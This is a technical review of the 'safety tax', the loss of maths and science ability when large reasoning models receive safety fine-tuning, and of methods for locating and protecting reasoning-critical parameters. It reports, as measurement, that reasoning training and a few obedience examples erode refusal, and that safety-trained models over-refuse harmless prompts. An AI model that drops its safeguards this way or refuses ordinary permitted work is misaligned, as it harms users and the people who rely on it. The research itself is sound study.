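# Locating reasoning-critical parameters and protecting them during safety fine-tuning

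## What safety fine-tuning changes inside a reasoning model

Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. It often makes large reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, worse at mathematics, science and code. Researchers call this loss the safety tax. One proposed remedy is to locate the parameters that reasoning depends on and limit how much safety training changes them.

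*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) notes that developers make nearly all large reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, from ordinary chat models without changing the architecture. The reasoning models differ in their weights, the billions of stored numbers that training adjusts. Developers use supervised training on long worked solutions, reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, or both.

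This extra training tends to weaken refusal. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) put 1,000 harmful questions to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, and an automated judge marked 16.7% of the answers as harmful. The rate was 60.4% for s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that starts from the same chat model, and 50.7% and 29.5% for two other reasoning models with the same parent, so the damage depends a good deal on the training recipe. The chain of thought itself seems to matter. In a controlled comparison across three base models, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that harmful compliance rose much more after training on maths data with chains of thought than after training on the same data without them. After training on the chains, 67.3% of responses to harmful requests contained a justification for complying (such as an educational purpose), compared with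 31.0% after training on the answers alone and 6.3% for the base model.

Some of the difference appears without any change to the weights, when the model writes a reasoning trace before it answers. Users of the Qwen3 models can switch this thinking mode on or off. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes at four model sizes. Thinking raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion parameters but only from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion.

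The usual repair is a second round of training, on refusals. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions with short refusals and brought its harmful score down to 0.8%, while its average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give the safety tax a formal definition. Let $J_r(\theta)$ be the average score of a model with weights $\theta$ on a set of reasoning problems, and let $\theta_0$ be the weights just before safety training. The tax is

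$$T_r = \max\big(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\big).$$

A model has a tax of zero if its reasoning stays level or improves. The baseline is always the reasoning model just before safety training, never the chat model it came from.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector for each, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it ("reads" from it, in the field's jargon) and adds the result back ("writes" to it). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

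A layer has two blocks, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and one leaves out the normalisation steps, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention module has several heads that work in parallel, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a head draws on. The value and output matrices determine what it copies from them and in what form it adds the copy to the residual stream. Because the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can delete one head without changing the others in its layer, although every later layer will then receive a different input.

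The MLP works on one token at a time. In models such as Llama 2 it has three matrices, known as the gate, up and down projections:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Neuron $j$ consists of row $j$ of the gate matrix, row $j$ of the up matrix and column $j$ of the down matrix. The two rows turn the incoming vector into a single number, the neuron's activation $a_j$. The neuron then adds its column, multiplied by $a_j$, to the stream. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) treats the output of an MLP as a sum over neurons, $\sum_j a_j W_{\text{down}}[:,j]$. Freezing a neuron completely requires freezing all three of its vectors.

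A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters has about 350,000 neurons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review evidence that single neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which is called polysemanticity. Elhage and colleagues attribute this to crowding, since one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Freezing a neuron to protect its role in algebra therefore also freezes any other roles it has.

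### Weights, activations, directions and subspaces

Studies that claim to have located reasoning or safety in a model have often located different kinds of things, such as weights or activations. A weight is a stored number that stays the same for every prompt until training changes it, while an activation is a number the model computes for each token. Ablation usually sets activations to zero or to an average, but a training method has to work on weights.

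Chen, Wang and colleagues studied refusal in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024). They compared three models before and after safety training and ranked neurons by how much their activations had changed. They then ran the less safe version and, at each token, replaced the activations of the 20,000 top-ranked neurons with those from the safety-trained version. This recovered over 90% of the trained model's safety, while replacing the activations of the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect. The 20,000 neurons made up between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total in these models. The safety training only rescaled activations and left the weights unchanged, so that each neuron would keep its meaning. The experiment therefore identifies neurons that can produce safer behaviour, but doesn't show which weights ordinary fine-tuning would have changed.

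A direction is a vector in the space of activations. Adding such a vector to the residual stream, or removing it, may make the model more or less likely to refuse, or to go back and check its work. A direction does not belong to any single neuron. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating every matrix that interacts with the stream would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same, so the stream's individual coordinates carry no special meaning. More than one direction can work, and Barez and colleagues warn that a vector that steers refusal may not fully describe how the model represents refusal. To protect a direction during training, researchers would still have to work out which weights write to it and which read from it.

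A subspace of weights is a set of combined changes to those weights. If reasoning depended only on the sum of two weights, training could raise one and lower the other by the same amount without doing harm. Freezing just one of them would block this harmless change, yet training could still do harm by changing the sum through the other weight. The same principle applies to real subspaces, which involve millions of weights, and it explains why some methods protect combinations of weights without freezing any individual weight.

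### How refusal training works

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer supplies harmful requests $x$ with model answers $y$, and training minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next token. The answers may be blunt refusals after a short fixed thought, or refusals at the end of a long safety-minded chain of thought. Nothing in the loss refers to the original model, so nothing discourages a large departure from it.

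Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request, a preferred one $y_w$ (say, a refusal) and a rejected one $y_l$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. Its starting point is nevertheless a reinforcement learning problem: maximise a reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. The best possible policy for that problem is

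$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the policy. The preference model depends only on the difference between the rewards of the two answers, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is an ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

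In this formula, $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training applies the KL constraint only through the ratios to the reference model and never computes a KL term. The parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of the constraint; in the original problem, a larger $\beta$ penalizes departures from the reference more heavily.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is reinforcement learning proper. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses, a judge or a program gives response $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes an advantage $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$ within the group. Responses that beat their group's average become more probable. The objective to maximise is

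$$J = \mathbb{E}\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big\}.$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote the response, and clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from one. The KL penalty is a separate term in this objective that discourages the model from moving away from a reference model. In safety fine-tuning, the reference model is the unsafe model that the developer wants to change, so *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty.

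DPO and GRPO both constrain the model's output probabilities on the training prompts. If those prompts are all harmful requests, the constraint does not directly limit changes in the model's mathematical ability. It also does not restrict which weights change, so any weight can change unless the developer intervenes.

### Locate, then protect

The proposal to protect reasoning directly is to locate the parameters it depends on and then protect them during safety fine-tuning. To locate them, researchers usually score every neuron or weight for importance on a small calibration set of problems, then test the high scorers by intervening on them. Many parameters matter for everything the model does, so researchers often filter out these general-purpose ones. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) takes the neurons that score highest on reasoning data, discards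 those that also score highly on other data, such as general instructions, and treats the rest as specific to reasoning.

Developers protect reasoning-critical parameters by altering the training step. An ordinary step changes the weights by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the safety loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Freezing sets the step to zero for whole components, such as layers. Masking does the same for individual weights or neurons by multiplying $g$ by a list of ones and zeros. A mask can also select which parameters to train instead of which to protect. *NeST* (2026) describes a method that freezes the entire model and trains only updates to neurons already identified as relevant to safety.

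Down-weighting is a softer method that either sets the multiplier between zero and one or adds a penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i c_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$, to the loss. The penalty discourages changes to weights with a high importance $c_i$. If all the $c_i$ are equal, it pulls every weight back towards its starting value with the same strength, so there is no need to locate the important weights. Latif and colleagues use a uniform rule of this kind, called anchored weight decay.

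A low-rank update (LoRA) restricts the change in a weight matrix to the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA also does not require locating the parameters that reasoning depends on. Yet *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports refusal on a par with full fine-tuning and reasoning close to the original model's, which makes LoRA an important baseline for any method that does locate them.

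Gradient projection protects a subspace. Niu and colleagues run general-task text through the model and collect the inputs to a weight matrix $W$ as the columns of a matrix $K$. They then allow only changes $\Delta$ with $\Delta K = 0$, so that $(W+\Delta)K = WK$ and the matrix's outputs for those inputs stay the same. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead builds the protected subspace from gradients on a small sample of general data. Sun and colleagues modify the safety gradient $g_s$ only when it conflicts with a current reasoning gradient $g_r$, that is, when $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle < 0$. They then subtract from $g_s$ its component along $g_r$.

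Freezing a neuron's weights does not guarantee that its function stays the same. A frozen neuron in layer 20 takes its input from a residual stream that nineteen trainable layers have written to, so its activation can change even though its weights don't. This may partly explain a result from the reverse problem, preserving safety while a model learns a new task. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, freezing safety-critical neurons did not generally prevent later fine-tuning attacks from succeeding. That finding applies only partly to protecting reasoning, because protection is harder against an attacker trying to break a safeguard than when a developer is trying to preserve a skill.

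### Three claims behind the proposal

This remedy can work as its proponents describe only if reasoning depends on parameters that researchers can find, safety training harms reasoning by changing those parameters, and the model can learn safe behaviour without changing them. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Whether researchers can find a set of reasoning-critical parameters depends partly on their methods. Barez and colleagues note that most techniques for tracing a model's computation explain the choice of a single token, while a chain of thought spans many. They also cite the hydra effect, in which disabling one component leads others to compensate. Ablating a component can therefore make it look dispensable even when the intact model relies on it.

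Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour by changing its weights, so attributing the lost accuracy to reasoning-critical parameters is informative only if changing them does more damage than equally large changes elsewhere. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead attributes the loss to the data, because safety examples usually come from other models or human writers and differ in style from the target model's own output. Rewriting one refusal dataset to match the target model improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with plain supervised fine-tuning, and the loss of reasoning grew with the mismatch. Both explanations could be true, since training on mismatched text could damage reasoning by changing reasoning-critical weights. But if better data removes most of the loss, there is much less left for parameter protection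 to prevent. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, which proposes a projection method, acknowledges that data curation, refusal calibration and optimiser settings may also contribute.

The LoRA result and the small share of neurons that Chen and colleagues needed to restore safe behaviour are encouraging signs that a model can learn safety elsewhere in the network. This is particularly difficult in reasoning models, though, because if a model argues its way to a harmful answer in the chain of thought, safety training has to change how that chain unfolds, and the model may use the same mechanisms to work through a proof. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict severely, projection can remove so much of the safety gradient that the model learns too little about safety.

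## How much reasoning is lost to safety training

Huang and colleagues, who coined the term "safety tax", measured the loss in a simplified version of DeepSeek-R1's training process, with reasoning training followed by safety training. They downloaded three existing reasoning models instead of training their own: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (DeepSeek-32B) and LIMO-32B.

The second stage was supervised fine-tuning of all the weights, with five passes over 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal, built for the study, pairs each harmful question with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. SafeChain, an existing dataset, contains long chains of thought generated by another reasoning model, with an analysis of the request and its consequences before the refusal. Training on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight GPUs.

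The reasoning benchmarks were AIME24 (30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition), MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA (198 doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions).

DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's scores on the three benchmarks by an average of 30.9 points. AIME24 fell from 40.0% to 13.3%, GPQA from 58.6% to 35.4% and MATH500 from 91.6% to 48.8%. These scores are lower than the original chat model's (16.7%, 40.4% and 65.2%), so ten minutes of safety training removed more than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered the scores by only 7.1 points on average, but 30.8% of the model's answers to harmful questions were still harmful, nearly twice the chat model's share.

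The other two models were tested for reasoning only on GPQA. After DirectRefusal, DeepSeek-32B lost 15.16 points on GPQA, and its harmful score fell from 50.7% to 6.3%. LIMO lost 14.64 points, and its harmful score fell from 29.5% to 1.2%. After SafeChain, DeepSeek-32B lost only one point, but its harmful score fell only to 42.1%. LIMO lost 8.1 points after SafeChain, and its harmful score rose slightly, to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues caution that all these results come from supervised fine-tuning and may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

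### Later measurements

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* includes a near-replication of Huang and colleagues' experiment. It trains s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate, weight decay and number of passes. GPQA accuracy fell to 35.4% in both experiments. MATH500 accuracy started at about 92% in both, but fell to 74.4% in the near-replication and 48.8% in the original. That difference is too large to be chance on 500 problems, so some unreported setting, such as the batch size or the limit on answer length, probably differed.

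The same paper found a larger loss in the smaller s1.1-7B, whose average over four benchmarks dropped from 57.8% to 18.5%. Reasoning accuracy fell as the amount of safety data grew, from 56.6% after 100 DirectRefusal examples to 16.4% after 600. But ten examples were enough to raise the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%, so much of the usual 1,000-example set may add little safety.

Other studies report far smaller losses. Sun and colleagues tested several safety methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which averaged 65.5% on five benchmarks of mathematics, code and general knowledge. After safety training, the averages ranged from 60.0% to 64.8%. Training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples with reasoned refusals, lowered performance by 4.0 points in this model but by 17.1 points in s1.1-7B. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks also differed, but it suggests that the loss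 does not depend on the dataset alone.

Latif and colleagues report almost no loss of reasoning with ESPG, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that earn a higher safety reward. They used anchored weight decay to limit how far the weights drifted. VibeThinker-3B solved 93.0% of 200 maths problems before training and 92.5% after, a loss of one problem. When they trained it with GRPO instead, it solved ten fewer than before training. The GRPO run used 1,000 training prompts and the ESPG run used 30, so the difference may not be due to the training algorithm alone.

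| Model | Safety training | Reasoning, before → after | Safety, before → after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4 → 32.5 | harmful answers 60.4 → 0.8 | Huang and colleagues |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 → 56.3 | harmful answers 60.4 → 30.8 | Huang and colleagues |
| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 → 18.5 | safe answers 38.3 → 99.5 | *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* |
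| s1.1-7B | STAR-1 | 57.8 → 40.7 | safe answers 38.3 → 98.4 | *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | STAR-1 | 65.5 → 61.5 | safety average 44.0 → 82.8 | Sun and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAVeR² | 65.5 → 64.8 | safety average 44.0 → 92.8 | Sun and colleagues |
| VibeThinker-3B | ESPG | 93.0 → 92.5 | unsafe responses 15.4 → 9.9 | Latif and colleagues |
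| VibeThinker-3B | GRPO | 93.0 → 88.0 | unsafe responses 15.4 → 15.2 | Latif and colleagues |

All figures are percentages, and each team used its own benchmarks and judges, so only comparisons within one source are reliable.

Some reports of preserved reasoning use a baseline other than the model before safety training. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) added a term to its safety loss that rewards agreement between the safety of the reasoning and the safety of the answer, and found higher scores on four reasoning benchmarks than without the term. This compares two versions of the same safety method, so it does not measure how much reasoning is lost to safety training.

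### How much of the difference is noise

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

On a 30-problem benchmark, the standard error is 8.9 points at 40% accuracy and 9.1 points at 50%. It is much smaller on the larger benchmarks, at 3.5 points on GPQA and 1.2 points on MATH500 for s1.1-32B before safety training.

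Take the effect of SafeChain on AIME24, where s1.1-32B went from 12 correct answers to 9. If the two scores came from separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{8.9^2+8.4^2}\approx 12.2$ points, more than the 10-point loss itself. But both scores come from the same 30 problems, and a hard problem tends to be hard for both versions. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking only at the problems on which the versions disagree. If $b$ problems were correct only before safety training and $c$ only after it, then

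$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

Huang and colleagues report only totals, so the values of $b$ and $c$ here are assumptions. With $b=3$ and $c=0$, the standard error shrinks to 5.5 points; with $b=5$ and $c=2$, it is 8.6. Even the first case is weak evidence, because if the two versions were equally good, three disagreements would all fall on one side a quarter of the time. The DirectRefusal result, a fall from 12 to 4, is stronger evidence. If the trained model solved nothing new, all eight disagreements went the same way, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

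Scores also vary between runs because reasoning models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. Averaging several answers per problem reduces this error but not the error from having only 30 problems. Latif and colleagues evaluated the same trained models twice with the randomness switched off and the same recorded settings, and still got different rankings. The GRPO model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points above the original model's in one evaluation and 5.5 points below it in the other. For their main results, they therefore drew eight responses per prompt and computed confidence intervals by resampling the prompts. They ran each training method only once, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

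Averages over benchmarks can make small differences look more reliable than they are. Sun and colleagues weight AIME24 equally with four larger benchmarks, so a single AIME problem moves their average by 0.67 points. Their own method, SAVeR², lowers that average by 0.68 points at 7 billion parameters. This loss includes a six-point drop on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, which small gains on three other benchmarks partly offset.

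### Why safety belongs beside reasoning

A model can keep its reasoning ability after safety training because the training barely changed it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports an example with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the original weights at low precision. After QLoRA training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B averaged 58.0% on reasoning, slightly above its starting score, but its reported scores on three safety benchmarks were unchanged. The reasoning score alone would make this look like a complete solution. With the same data rewritten in the model's own style, QLoRA reached 98.7% safety and 59.2% on reasoning, so the low-rank format alone does not explain the earlier lack of safety improvement.

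*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) finds that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on SafeChain reasons about as well as the original, but describes the gain in safety as relatively limited. The paper's own method, PreSafe, improved safety much more while keeping reasoning near the original level. A rival method, R2D, reduced reasoning performance more, particularly on AIME24 and GPQA in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

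A third measurement, how often a model refuses harmless requests, changes the comparison again. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the SafeChain model refused only 2% of harmless prompts, but just 59.3% of its answers to harmful ones were safe. The STAR-1 model was safe 94.3% of the time but refused 35% of harmless prompts. A common way to combine the safety rate with the share of harmless prompts not refused is the harmonic mean, which penalises a low value in either. The result is 73.9 for the SafeChain model and 76.9 for the STAR-1 model, nearly equal even though a user would find the two models very different.

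Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing methods at the same level of safety, or by varying the strength of each method and plotting its safety and reasoning scores. This isn't necessary when one method does better on both, as ESPG did against the GRPO run on VibeThinker-3B, which lost five points on maths with no clear gain in safety. When one method is safer and the other preserves reasoning better, as with DirectRefusal and SafeChain, the two scores alone don't show which has the better trade-off.

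### Lost or unexpressed ability

A safety-trained model's answer to a maths benchmark problem can be marked wrong for several reasons. Safety training may have damaged the computations that solve the problem, or it may have taught the model to skip or shorten its chain of thought. The model may also have given the right answer in a form the scoring program didn't recognise, or refused a harmless problem. In all but the first case, the model's ability to solve the problem may be intact.

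DirectRefusal seems especially likely to cause unexpressed losses, since it trains the model on 1,000 examples in which the reasoning stops after one sentence. There are signs that this happens. After the training, s1.1-7B repeated the dataset's stock phrases and answered only 49.8% of the XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, down from 100%. The trained model's responses to MATH500 problems also shared few words with the original model's, which the distribution-refinement paper attributes to the same phrases. The refusal template therefore apparently appeared in answers to ordinary math problems too, though the paper does not report how often.

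Skipped thinking probably explains only part of the loss. A reasoning model that merely stopped reasoning aloud should do about as well as the chat model it came from, but after safety training s1.1-32B did clearly worse than that on MATH500. Refusals or damage to its reasoning ability could account for the rest.

Scoring problems may also contribute. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while the chat model it was trained from scored 57.4%. Reasoning training is unlikely to have destroyed half of the model's knowledge. The evaluation allowed 5,000 tokens for the thought and the answer together, and long thoughts may have used up the limit before the model could answer. Latif and colleagues found a similar problem in a safety benchmark, where VibeThinker-3B produced a final answer to only 63.8% of the prompts. Counting the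 missing answers as safe would have lowered its unsafe rate from 18.3% to 11.7% without any additional refusals.

Response length is the simplest diagnostic, but it is ambiguous. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) trained small reasoning models to prefer shorter answers and found that accuracy stayed relatively high, so shorter responses don't prove that a model has lost ability. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer responses were more often wrong, and that those near the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong. Changing a model's thinking habits can also reduce accuracy, even when no safety data is involved. *Think in Blocks* (2025) trained a model on a mix of examples with no thinking and with deep thinking, and its accuracy dropped by 23.9% before reinforcement learning restored it.

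A better test is to make the model reason by writing the opening words of an ordinary chain of thought and letting it continue. If accuracy recovers, the model still had the ability but had stopped using it. Sorting the wrong answers into refusals, unfinished answers, unreadable answers and real mistakes would take even less work. Huang and colleagues report neither test, so their results don't show how much of the 30.9-point loss was lost ability.

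Brief retraining is another way to test whether a model has lost knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a small model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They next retrained the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It got almost all of them right when they retrained it from a point early in its training on the new people, and 96% when they retrained it from the end of that training. The retraining examples didn't contain the test answers, so the model must have kept the facts. The researchers call this spurious forgetting.

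Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in safety. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that instructed it to obey absolutely reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. The pattern may not hold for mathematical reasoning. About a thousand worked solutions were enough to turn a chat model into s1.1, so a safety-trained model that recovers after brief retraining may be learning to reason afresh. A retraining test for reasoning therefore needs a control. The chat model should get the same retraining, to check whether the safety-trained model improves faster.

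Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how new training can hide old knowledge. In their simplified model the network looks up each fact with a vector, or key,

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys share. Suppose the answers to all the new facts come from one part of the vocabulary. Early in training, the internal representation $h_a$ of every old fact then changes at approximately the rate

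$$\dot h_a=-\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

with $\bar\delta$ the average error gradient on the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so the representations all move together and keep their positions relative to one another. The model starts to favour the new answers and the old ones disappear from its output, although the information that separates them survives. Changes specific to individual facts build up more slowly, and those do cause lasting loss.

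Palit and colleagues trained a transformer on synthetic biographies, then continued training on new facts alone. Recall of some old facts collapsed, partly returned during this training, and then slowly declined. Accuracy measured at the lowest point would have suggested that those facts had been erased. In a pretrained language model, they restored old facts by removing one direction from each weight update. DirectRefusal resembles their set-up in that its new answers are nearly all alike, but they tested only factual recall, so extending their findings to reasoning is speculative.

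If safety training damages the weights that carry out mathematical steps, the obvious remedy is to protect those weights. If the model has learned to skip its chain of thought, the change may lie in whatever determines whether it starts reasoning or refuses. Freezing the neurons that matter for algebra wouldn't prevent that change, and training on a few ordinary problems with full reasoning might help more. Unnecessary refusals can be reduced by adding harmless examples to the safety data. Sun and colleagues cut false refusals from 47.7% to 22.3% this way, though their average safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. Fixing a formatting failure may only require a better scoring program or a longer answer limit.

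Protecting weights can still help when an ability is hidden rather than lost. Zheng and colleagues found that freezing the bottom layers during new training raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried that store no old data reached at most 22%. They say those layers mattered because they connected the question format to facts the model already had. The equivalent weights in a reasoning model may be those that start a chain of thought, and importance scores calculated on finished maths solutions could easily miss them.

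## Evidence from removing layers and attention heads

Ablation is the most direct way to test whether a model's reasoning depends on a component. The researcher switches off one layer or attention head and reruns the reasoning benchmark. A large drop in the score shows that the model needed the component for those problems, but the component may not be specific to reasoning, because removing it may have damaged the model's ability to write coherent text at all.

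Testing the model on a control task, such as trivia questions, helps to show whether a removal damaged reasoning in particular or the model in general. Removing random components of the same kind also helps, because it shows how much damage any removal of that size would do. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, ablated eight heads selected for their influence on how a model weighs evidence. Accuracy on a related task fell by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 points for random sets of heads matched by number and layer. A single random set may be unrepresentative, so *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) drew five for each set size and averaged the results.

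### Zeroing, averaging and patching

Researchers can switch off a component in several ways. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, write the output of an attention head on input $x$ as

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x),$$

where $\mu$ is its average over a reference set of prompts and $\delta(x)$ is the part specific to this input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. If later layers have come to rely on the constant part, zeroing can do harm that has nothing to do with the information the head carried.

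Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, store an activation from a clean prompt and insert it while the model processes a corrupted prompt that has a different correct answer. If the model's output shifts towards the clean answer, the component carries information that affects the answer. Inserting an activation from an unrelated prompt into the clean run is a form of removal called resample ablation. Chen and colleagues' experiment on safety neurons also used a kind of patching, but between two versions of a model.

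The choice of ablation method can change the result. Transformers rescale the residual stream before using it, so deleting one vector from the stream also changes the size of everything else. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that zeroing a head could raise the score of the correct next token even when that head had been contributing to it. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes that problems with zero ablation have cast some doubt on older localisation studies. Mean ablation is an alternative, but it is hard to apply to reasoning because it needs reference prompts with a similar structure, and chains of thought vary widely in length and content.

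### The layers that mathematics depends on

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed layers one at a time from four variants each of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, a model distilled from a stronger reasoner's solutions, and a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They removed each layer by setting all its attention and MLP weights to zero, so that it added nothing to the residual stream. They then tested the model on 1,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, the 500 problems of MATH500 and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA.

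Accuracy in mathematics depended heavily on a few layers. In the Qwen models, removing layer 23 caused the sharpest drop, and removing nearby layers caused smaller ones. In the Llama models, the drops came mostly from removing layers 15 and 18. Removing a critical layer cut accuracy by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, no layer stood out, and the largest drops were only 10–30%. Without layer 1 in Qwen, or the first two layers in Llama, the models could not write coherent text, so those layers matter for every task.

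The same layers were critical in all four variants and at all five difficulty levels of MATH500. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pretraining establishes this pattern and that later training refines it without changing which layers are critical. If so, a developer could locate the layers once and reuse the result when protecting parameters. But none of the eight models was a reasoning model that had then gone through safety fine-tuning, which is the case this report concerns.

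Even a single critical layer contains a very large number of weights to protect. Layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B has about 233 million, and both its attention module and its MLP contributed to the drop in performance. At layer 18 in Llama, removing the MLP caused nearly all the damage, so protecting only the attention heads there would leave the more important part of the layer unprotected.

In one problem from the published sample answers, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model must work out how many hours she needs for 120 pages. Without layer 23, the Qwen base model correctly calculated a rate of 0.4 pages per minute and set up the division 120/0.4, but got 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, the Llama base model calculated 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96. Both models used a sensible method but got the arithmetic wrong, which suggests that these layers may matter more for calculation than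 for planning, although there is only one such example per model.

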